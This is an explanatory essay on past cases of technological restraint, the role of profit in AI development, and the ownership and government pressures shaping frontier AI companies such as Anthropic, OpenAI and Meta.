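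No global treaty forbids either practice, and inspectors could not watch every fertility clinic. Compliance has depended on national law, the opinion of colleagues, and the tendency of scientists who break the rule to want credit for it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from the project. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, but in 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

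Nobody has yet produced a verified human clone, though scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Parents have had relatively little need for human cloning, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. A government that used cloning to produce cleverer citizens would have to wait decades for the benefit.

### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners could cross the Atlantic in about half the usual time, and in the 1960s the American, British, French and Soviet governments all paid for their development. The difficulty was the sonic boom. In 1964 American officials sent supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Campaigners also objected to the cost to taxpayers and warned of possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding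 Boeing's airliner in 1971, and two years later the American aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land, a rule that was hard to break unnoticed because a boom is audible for miles.

Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service. Each burned a great deal of fuel to carry about 100 people, so Concorde would probably have struggled even without the ban. But the ban also closed off the routes across the United States that might have paid for a better version. Air forces kept their supersonic jets throughout. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban.

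### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best documented of these cases, thanks to Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion in value and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by resisting nuclear power. Local protests grew into national movements, and politicians responded to them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

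The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts estimates in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that safety rules multiplied the cost of building a plant by ten. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity reduced costs by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protest led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small experiments, so they learned less about building plants cheaply and safely. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry.

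A country can't hide a commercial reactor, so these rules were easy to enforce. But they applied only within each country's borders, and France got most of its electricity from reactors while Italy had none. The restraint is now loosening in places. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, once its owner restarts it.

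### How common is restraint?

These are only a few examples. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme, even though societies slow down valuable technologies all the time. Her list includes genetically modified food, fracking and research on human subjects. She notes that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year.

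Grace, who founded AI Impacts, also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. If a drug as valuable as penicillin could be delayed for 11 years without anyone trying to hold it back, a deliberate effort might delay a technology considerably.

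She also doesn't think restraint requires a world government. People in different countries can hold back because they share the same fear, because their colleagues would shun them, or because their governments separately pass similar laws, as happened with human cloning. She argues that good information may be enough to stop developers when the technology is likely to kill them. Even in a race, speed isn't always the best strategy. In one of her models, a developer with a reckless rival does best by giving up any chance of winning and putting all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer.

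To test such claims, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Heninger studied two cases besides nuclear power.

Geoengineering has been held back, in particular spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Small campaign groups have still stopped outdoor experiments, and opponents then object that nobody has shown the method to be safe.

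The other was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran none until several vaccines already had approval. AI Impacts attributes the delay to the incentives of the ethics boards that must approve trials. A board takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but almost never for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

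Maas, who has searched more widely, lists military projects that the United States considered and dropped. They include radioactive "death dust", an orbiting belt of half a billion copper needles for radio communication, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Such projects leave little trace, like the inventions that earlier rulers suppressed, so people may underestimate how often restraint has worked.

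But some of the cases on Maas's list are doubtful. It includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but villagers there kept thousands of guns. It also attributes the decline of the early electric car to the more masculine image of petrol engines, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Maas separates technologies that people gave up on principle from those that looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and admits that the motives are often hard to tell apart. In a comment on Grace's work, he said he had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

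### Were these technologies easy to give up?

People who believe that competition drives technology can reply, as Barnett and colleagues did, that people hold back only technologies that offer no overwhelming advantage. For example, Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he did not need, and airlines lost money on supersonic flight.

The objection is strong, and AI Impacts concedes part of it. Its figures for geoengineering and vaccine trials measure what society would gain. An oil company could not charge everyone who benefited from geoengineering, and it's not clear that Pfizer would have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts says this uncertainty about who would have profited is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

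But a technology can also look unprofitable because people held it back. Nuclear power might be cheaper today if companies had built more of it, and nobody knows how good a successor to Concorde would have been. It is therefore fairer to judge a technology by what people expected of it at the time. In the 1960s, several governments expected supersonic travel to be the future of aviation.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the objection because they clearly give a country a military edge. Dozens of governments considered them, and most went without. But two superpowers were offering protection, applying pressure and controlling much of the relevant technology. Neither superpower held back from building the hydrogen bomb itself. The record since 1945 therefore gives some hope that powerful states can keep a decisive technology from weaker ones, but much less hope that they can refrain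 from developing it themselves.

### Who imposed the restraint?

Most of these decisions had little to do with rulers who felt threatened. Officials ended the American germ warfare programme and wrote the rules that made reactors expensive. Public opposition drove the restrictions on supersonic flight and nuclear power. Scientists led the objections to cloning and geoengineering. In 1974, genetic engineers paused some of their own experiments until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. The pause was short, and a large biotechnology industry followed.

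The closest case to the political replacement effect in Maas's collection is OGAS, a computer network that Soviet planners proposed in the 1960s to manage the whole economy. The leadership refused to fund it fully in 1970, and historians usually put much of the blame on a finance minister who feared it would strengthen a rival agency. The nuclear powers also protected their position by discouraging other states from building the bomb, but they feared losing power to those states rather than to their own citizens.

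The cases since 1945 are only weak evidence that rulers have stopped blocking technologies out of self-interest. AI Impacts' definition excludes self-interested bans, because a ruler who bans a machine to stay in power is worried about a harm that would affect him directly. Elected leaders and dictators may also describe a selfish ban as a safety measure. Still, the cases show that people with no power to protect can also hold technologies back, usually because they fear accidents or have moral objections.

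### How does AI compare?

| Technology | Profit for the developer | Military value | Possible producers | Are the inputs visible? | How easily can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Little | Very high | Dozens of states | Mostly | With difficulty |
| Biological weapons | Little | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Many states, perhaps small groups | Hardly | Easily, with a sample and skill |
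| Cloning and heritable gene editing | Small so far | None for decades | Many laboratories | Hardly | Fairly easily |
| Supersonic airliners | Mostly losses | Little beyond existing jets | A few manufacturers | Yes | With difficulty |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, with rivals such as coal | Indirect | A few suppliers | Yes | With difficulty |
| Frontier AI | Potentially very high | High | About five at the frontier | Partly | Hard to train, easy to copy once released |

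In terms of profit, AI looks harder to restrain than any of the other technologies. Maas observes that people have found it easier to abandon projects that would take a long time, might not succeed and had nothing to sell along the way, especially when a single institution controlled the work. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they train the next. He adds that public aversion, which did much to restrain cloning and nuclear power, seems weaker for AI, though he wrote that in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

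The comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging too. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack. This gave the superpowers a natural place to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful, so two rivals with equally good systems would both still have reason to improve them.

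The number of AI producers is more favourable to restraint. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, but that is no longer true at the frontier. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about as much as the Manhattan Project did, in today's money. Five companies, all under the authority of two or three governments, are easier to regulate than every fertility clinic in the world.

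Those governments could also find the largest data centres fairly easily, but it would be harder to tell what was happening inside them. AI Impacts notes that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a powerful AI may look just like one updating a search engine. An inspector would face a problem similar to the one with the vaccine factory, and would need access to the computers or their records.

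AI differs most from a reactor or an airliner in how easily it can be copied. Anyone who obtains a finished model can duplicate it at almost no cost and run it on far less hardware than its training required. Any restraint would therefore have to take effect before a developer releases the model or a thief steals it. Uranium inspectors have an easier job, because a country that learns how to build a bomb still has to find the material for each one.

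AI Impacts also raises the problem of how much failure the world can tolerate. The harm from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that prevents most dangerous plants prevents most of the danger. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put three children at risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, rules that worked only as well as those on reactors or gene editing would not be enough.

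## Does profit alone explain how fast AI develops?

AI companies can sell one model while they train the next, which the builders of reactors and supersonic airliners could not do. If profit alone set the pace of AI, it would matter little who founded these companies or what governments wanted from them, because someone would have built similar systems at about the same time.

### Profit earned and profit expected

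Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic has not yet made much money from its revenue growth. Its operating expenses came to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, its only one in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. It also booked $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees'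 donations to charity.

The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion, but that figure is misleading. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment, made because investors held notes convertible into shares and the shares had risen in value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counts the company as profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Overall, Anthropic probably roughly breaks even.

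Anthropic is counting on doing much better soon. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the coming year, which is less than the committed payments even before salaries. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times the current rate of revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it could cover a shortfall for a while, but not until 2030.

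The largest technology firms are also building AI infrastructure ahead of the returns from it. They are expected to spend a further $745 billion in 2026 alone, according to Morales (2026), *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to pay more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion of this. Three months earlier, its commitments stood at $902 billion, according to *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, from the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻.

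Not all of this money is for AI. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), another Chinese report on the Bloomberg count, notes that the count includes Meta's consumer gadgets and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases, some lasting 30 years. Still, the building has cost so much that free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to stay negative until 2028.

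These companies are therefore responding to the profit they expect, which depends on what they believe about AI. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and has a one in ten chance of returning 2,000. An investor who believes those odds expects an average return of 200 and will build it, even though it will probably lose money. An investor who puts the chance at one in 25 expects only 80 and will not. Both want profit equally, but they decide differently because they disagree about the technology.

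Rivalry also affects how much companies invest in AI. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. A company with a profitable business may spend heavily on AI without expecting to improve on its present position, if it thinks it would otherwise lose that business to a competitor.

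Expected profit can explain why companies are spending on this scale now. It may not explain how they came to expect such large profits, or why particular people began this work when it earned nothing.

### OpenAI's start as a nonprofit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman had argued for entering the competition seven months earlier, when he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

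OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. By 2017 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. In 2019 they set up a company that could take investors' money, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the cap.

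OpenAI probably did change the pace of AI development. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had capable chatbots by 2021. But its search business was bringing in more than $100 billion a year, and it kept the chatbots largely to itself. Google was behaving like Arrow's monopolist, with existing profits to protect. OpenAI, which had no such profits, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival within ten weeks.

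A start-up founded for profit might have done the same thing. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and it attracted private investors long before it had anything to sell. But it sold itself to Google in 2014, which is partly why Altman and Musk wanted another laboratory. Their motive may have brought the chatbot race forward by a year or two, but someone would probably have started it eventually.

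OpenAI's history after 2017 supports the profit explanation much better than its founding does. Whatever its founders wanted, staying at the frontier took more money than donors would give, and investors expected a return. A laboratory that refused to sell anything could have continued its research, but it would have fallen behind. This competitive selection among companies affects even people who did not set out to make money.

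### Founders with other motives

Other people in the field have given reasons besides money. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected governments to misuse his research but said he continued it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Their 2021 incorporation document, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the improvement of humanity. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against this kind of public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects.

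Such statements are easy to make, so it is more useful to look at decisions that required the company to give something up. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in an enormous market, which a company interested only in profit would probably not have done. But the wait delayed popular chatbots by a few months at most.

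Safety research also sped up AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked mainly on safety, published a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts, a separate model learns to predict which attempts they will prefer, and the system learns to produce attempts that this model rates highly. The method later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, which made ChatGPT possible. Companies would have wanted something similar for purely commercial reasons, but the researchers developed it early, and for other reasons.

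By 2026 Anthropic could pursue its stated mission and its commercial interest by doing much the same things. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as getting AI to do the research that produces better AI, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A founder who believes this might want to stay at the frontier to make the technology safer, and may therefore build AI as quickly as one who wants to get rich. Observers can't tell these motives apart by watching a company train its next model.

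### Ethics teams under competitive pressure

Ethical concerns could still matter if employees could use them to delay or change a product. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined whether they could at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He looked for what he calls ethics suppression, in which a company's ethics reviewers and review procedures have little effect on its decisions. He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible.

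Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded them by hand under five headings: what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures could influence development or release, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could raise concerns and get a decision delayed, and what happened in the end. He reported a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

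He found that all four companies had visible ethics structures, but that these were often advisory and had limited influence when the pressure to release products was high. Google had dismissed two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and had spread responsibility for ethics across so many departments that disputes were hard to resolve. Several leading safety researchers had left OpenAI. Meta often dealt with problems after release instead of preventing them. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had well-established review procedures.

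This is weak evidence that competition caused the problem. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had been through public controversies over ethics, so he could not compare them with a company under little pressure. The dismissals at Google took place in December 2020 and February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT set off the present race. He also treats Microsoft as a case of the same pressure even though it had no visible conflict, so it is unclear what evidence would have changed his conclusion.

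Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records, so he could describe patterns but not the companies' intentions. Public documents may also give too gloomy a picture, because the news covers researchers who resign in protest but usually not reviews that quietly stop a bad product. The study is consistent with profit overriding other motives inside these companies, but showing how often that happens would require interviews and records of delayed products.

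### Government money and government orders

Governments paid for some neural network research when there was little profit in it. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public money, funded a programme led by Hinton when many computer scientists considered neural networks a dead end. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their company within months. As Dafoe argued, cheap computing would probably have led somebody to the same breakthrough eventually, but public money helped it happen before companies were interested.

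Direct subsidies are now a small part of American spending on AI. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States, about a twentieth of what Morales expected the technology firms to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. China relies more on the state. In 2024 it created a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry, and some local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. Without such help, a company seeking only profit would usually buy better foreign chips if it could, so the government has changed the industry's direction as well as adding money.

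State direction can also make research worse. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu cites his own study of Chinese universities, where researchers appeared to change their topics to please deans and party officials. Although China's leaders want more innovation, he suspects this kind of control will hold it back.

Export controls are the clearest case of a government overruling the profit motive. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia wanted to keep selling there, so it designed weaker chips that the rules allowed. When the government restricted one of these in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese developers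 and gave them a reason to find methods that need less computing. Commercial interests still mattered, though. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Governments can also influence AI companies as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic, one of the four, refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court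 upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Profit does not easily explain Anthropic's refusal, which risked losing it other customers too. But the refusal may still have made commercial sense, because the contract was worth little more than 1% of what Anthropic later took in during a single quarter, and its employees and some of its customers may have liked the decision. The government's response did not visibly slow the company, whose revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Trump's order. So far the dispute has affected which companies supply the American government more than how fast AI develops.

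### Why give models away?

Profit can also explain why a company releases open-weight models, which people can use without paying the developer. A company can profit from giving away one product if it earns its money from another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it already depended on Apple's rules for phone apps, and he expected outside developers to improve an open model and make it cheaper to run. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

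Liang described DeepSeek's openness as more a matter of culture than of commerce, and thought it earned a company respect and attracted talented people. But attracting talent is also good for business. Openness helps Chinese firms find users abroad, because customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company can run an open-weight model on their own computers. No single motive explains all the releases, but there is usually a plausible commercial one.

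Openness has mostly changed who takes part. Universities, small companies and governments that could never have trained a frontier model can now adapt a model that is only months behind the frontier. Openness could speed up progress at the frontier, because engineers everywhere can learn from a published model, or slow it down, because free competitors may leave the leaders with less money for the next model. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have been responsible.

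### Who decides what kind of AI to build?

Even if all companies want only profit, they might build different kinds of AI under different conditions. Acemoglu argues that at any time a society could use what it knows to develop several technologies, each of which would benefit different people. For example, digital technology could automate a job, or it could give the worker better information and new tasks. He thinks the choice depends partly on who has power, which affects it through taxes, subsidies, labour law and workers' bargaining strength. It also depends on what he calls vision, meaning what technology developers consider possible and desirable.

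He applies this to AGI. In his view, the belief that AGI is feasible and desirable reflects a choice about whom digital technologies should replace and whom they should favour, not just scientific progress. He argues that technology leaders have preferred automation partly because they found ways to profit from it, but also because they tend to see workers as fallible and dispensable.

In the mathematical model in the lecture, a supplier of technology chooses α, which measures how heavily production relies on capital instead of labour. The supplier picks the α that maximises

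Y − B(1 − κ)(1 − η)Γ(α).

Y is the economy's total output, which also depends on α, and B is a constant. Γ(α) is the cost of developing a technology with that α. A subsidy for capital-intensive technology raises κ, and a preference for such technology among researchers raises η. Both make automation look cheaper to the supplier, and a subsidy and a preference of the same size have the same effect on the supplier's choice.

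In a simplified example, a tool that helps workers would add 110 to output, a tool that replaces them would add 100, and each costs 60 to develop. The helpful tool yields 50 after costs and the replacement tool 40, so a neutral developer builds the helpful one. A 10% subsidy for automation cuts the cost of the replacement tool to 54 and raises its yield to 46, still less than 50. But a developer so keen on automation that the replacement tool seems to cost 20% less values that tool at 52 after costs, and builds it.

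The usual reply is that market demand sets the direction of technology. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler showed that the number of patents for railway equipment and several other capital goods tended to rise and fall after investment in those goods did, as though inventors were responding to demand. On this view, the developer in the example makes a mistake by earning 40 when it could have earned 50, and a rival that doesn't share its enthusiasm can build the helpful tool and take its customers. Acemoglu's model has no such rival because a single monopolist supplies the technology. Actual AI companies compete hard, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models and could switch to another company if they wanted something else.

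This is a good reply to the argument about vision, at least where rivals and their investors do not all share the same enthusiasm. It is weaker against the argument about power, because power also affects what customers want. An employer pays for what raises its own profit, which may not be what raises output most. Suppose the replacement tool would also let employers keep 15 that they now pay in wages. Employers would then gain 115 from it and only 110 from the helpful tool, even if they kept everything the helpful tool added. A developer with no ideology would build the replacement tool, although it adds less to output. Stronger unions or a different tax system could reverse that choice even if every company still sought profit.

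Acemoglu has stronger evidence about the effects of automation than about the alternatives to it. He reports that automation accounts for roughly 50–70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980. This shows that the choice of technology can greatly affect workers, but not that companies could have developed equally productive technology that was better for them.

The distinction between helping and replacing workers is also harder to apply to frontier AI than to earlier machines. A model that can help a programmer with difficult work may be able to do the work alone a year later. Whether it helps or replaces workers then depends less on the developer and more on the employer who buys it, so a government that wanted to influence the outcome would have to change employers' incentives as well as developers'.

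## Who controls AI development now, and what do they want?

Employers decide how to use AI, but a much smaller group decides which systems they can buy. Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at four of the five frontier developers. Governments can overrule these founders on some matters, and the US and Chinese governments have both tried to.

### Owners and executives

Founders can sell most of a company and still control it by issuing shares with unequal votes. At Meta, the public buys shares with one vote each, while Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten. Meta (2026) reported that in April he owned 13% of the company but held 60.8% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar arrangement at Google's parent company, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Elon Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment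 No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes at about 82.4% once SpaceX had sold shares to the public.

| Frontier developer | Who controls it | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% |
| SpaceXAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | 82.4% |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, though a trust picks most of the directors | 50.1% together |
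| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which has eight directors | Appoints the whole board |

Other shareholders can complain but can't win a vote. In June 2026 a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31% of the votes, although an estimated 96% of votes from outside shareholders were in favour. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that, four days after SpaceX listed its shares, a shareholder group wrote to the American securities regulator to object that SpaceX had not told investors about the xAI co-founders who left after the takeover.

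Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any profit, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that issuing more stock cannot dilute this share, and that it lapses only if fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up only about a tenth of the company.

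A second special share belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thought this group looked suited to good corporate governance, not AI safety. He also concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. It will matter more if enough founders leave, because its share never expires.

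Some companies have influence over Anthropic without having votes. Amazon and Google own non-voting stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Broadcom's influence comes more from the equipment, which Anthropic would find hard to do without, than from its stock.

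No founder controls OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft did, but only the foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also let the foundation veto new models. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to oversee.

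OpenAI's history suggests that such rights are hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

Founder control weakens the pressure that investors can put on executives, but not the pressure from competitors. If Zuckerberg halved Meta's spending on AI, investors could sue him or sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote him. He would still risk losing customers and researchers to rivals. The people who run these companies therefore have more freedom than most chief executives to act on their own beliefs.

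In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems among AI leaders. He identified 19 leading AI executives and investors, then analysed 14 texts by the seven who had written most on the subject. He labelled sentences that expressed this trust and sentences that went against it, including those that took risks seriously. To score each text, he counted the labels per thousand words, giving some double weight, and subtracted the second total from the first.

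Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. The authors often acknowledged risks, but commonly went on to propose more technology as the remedy. They also disagreed a good deal. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the most one-sided texts in favour of technology, while remarks by Dario Amodei in 2023 about Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly the other way. After the release of ChatGPT, enthusiasm rose and positions moved further apart.

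These results are weak evidence about executives as a whole. Three of the seven authors are venture capitalists, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had published nothing that met the criteria. With only two texts per person, one unusual essay could look like a change of mind. The texts were also written to persuade, so they show what these people wanted readers to think. Their companies have behaved more alike than the essays suggest, since all five have kept training more capable models.

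### The US federal government

Under President Trump, the federal government has mostly promoted AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. His administration's July 2025 plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, made global dominance in AI a national goal and promised faster permits for data centres. In December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

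The administration has also tried to influence what AI companies build and whom they sell it to. It controls exports of advanced chips and can set conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025, it ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity policies as an example of ideology it objected to. A company doesn't have to sell to the government, but one that wants to may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

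Regulators can act without new laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. This came only weeks after the leading companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, so the government was cooperating with these companies while investigating two of them.

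### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict between the government and a frontier developer began over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. The contract, agreed in July 2025, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. From about September, the department pressed Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, according to The Washington Times (2026).

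Officials who answer to an elected president can reasonably object to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may lawfully do. The supplier can reasonably reply that surveillance laws were written when no agency could read everyone's messages, and that it knows better than its customers when its product is too unreliable to choose targets.

Negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026, Trump issued his order against Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the supply-chain designation, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. This kind of designation is meant for suppliers whose products could let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production. Within a day of the designation, OpenAI announced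 its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

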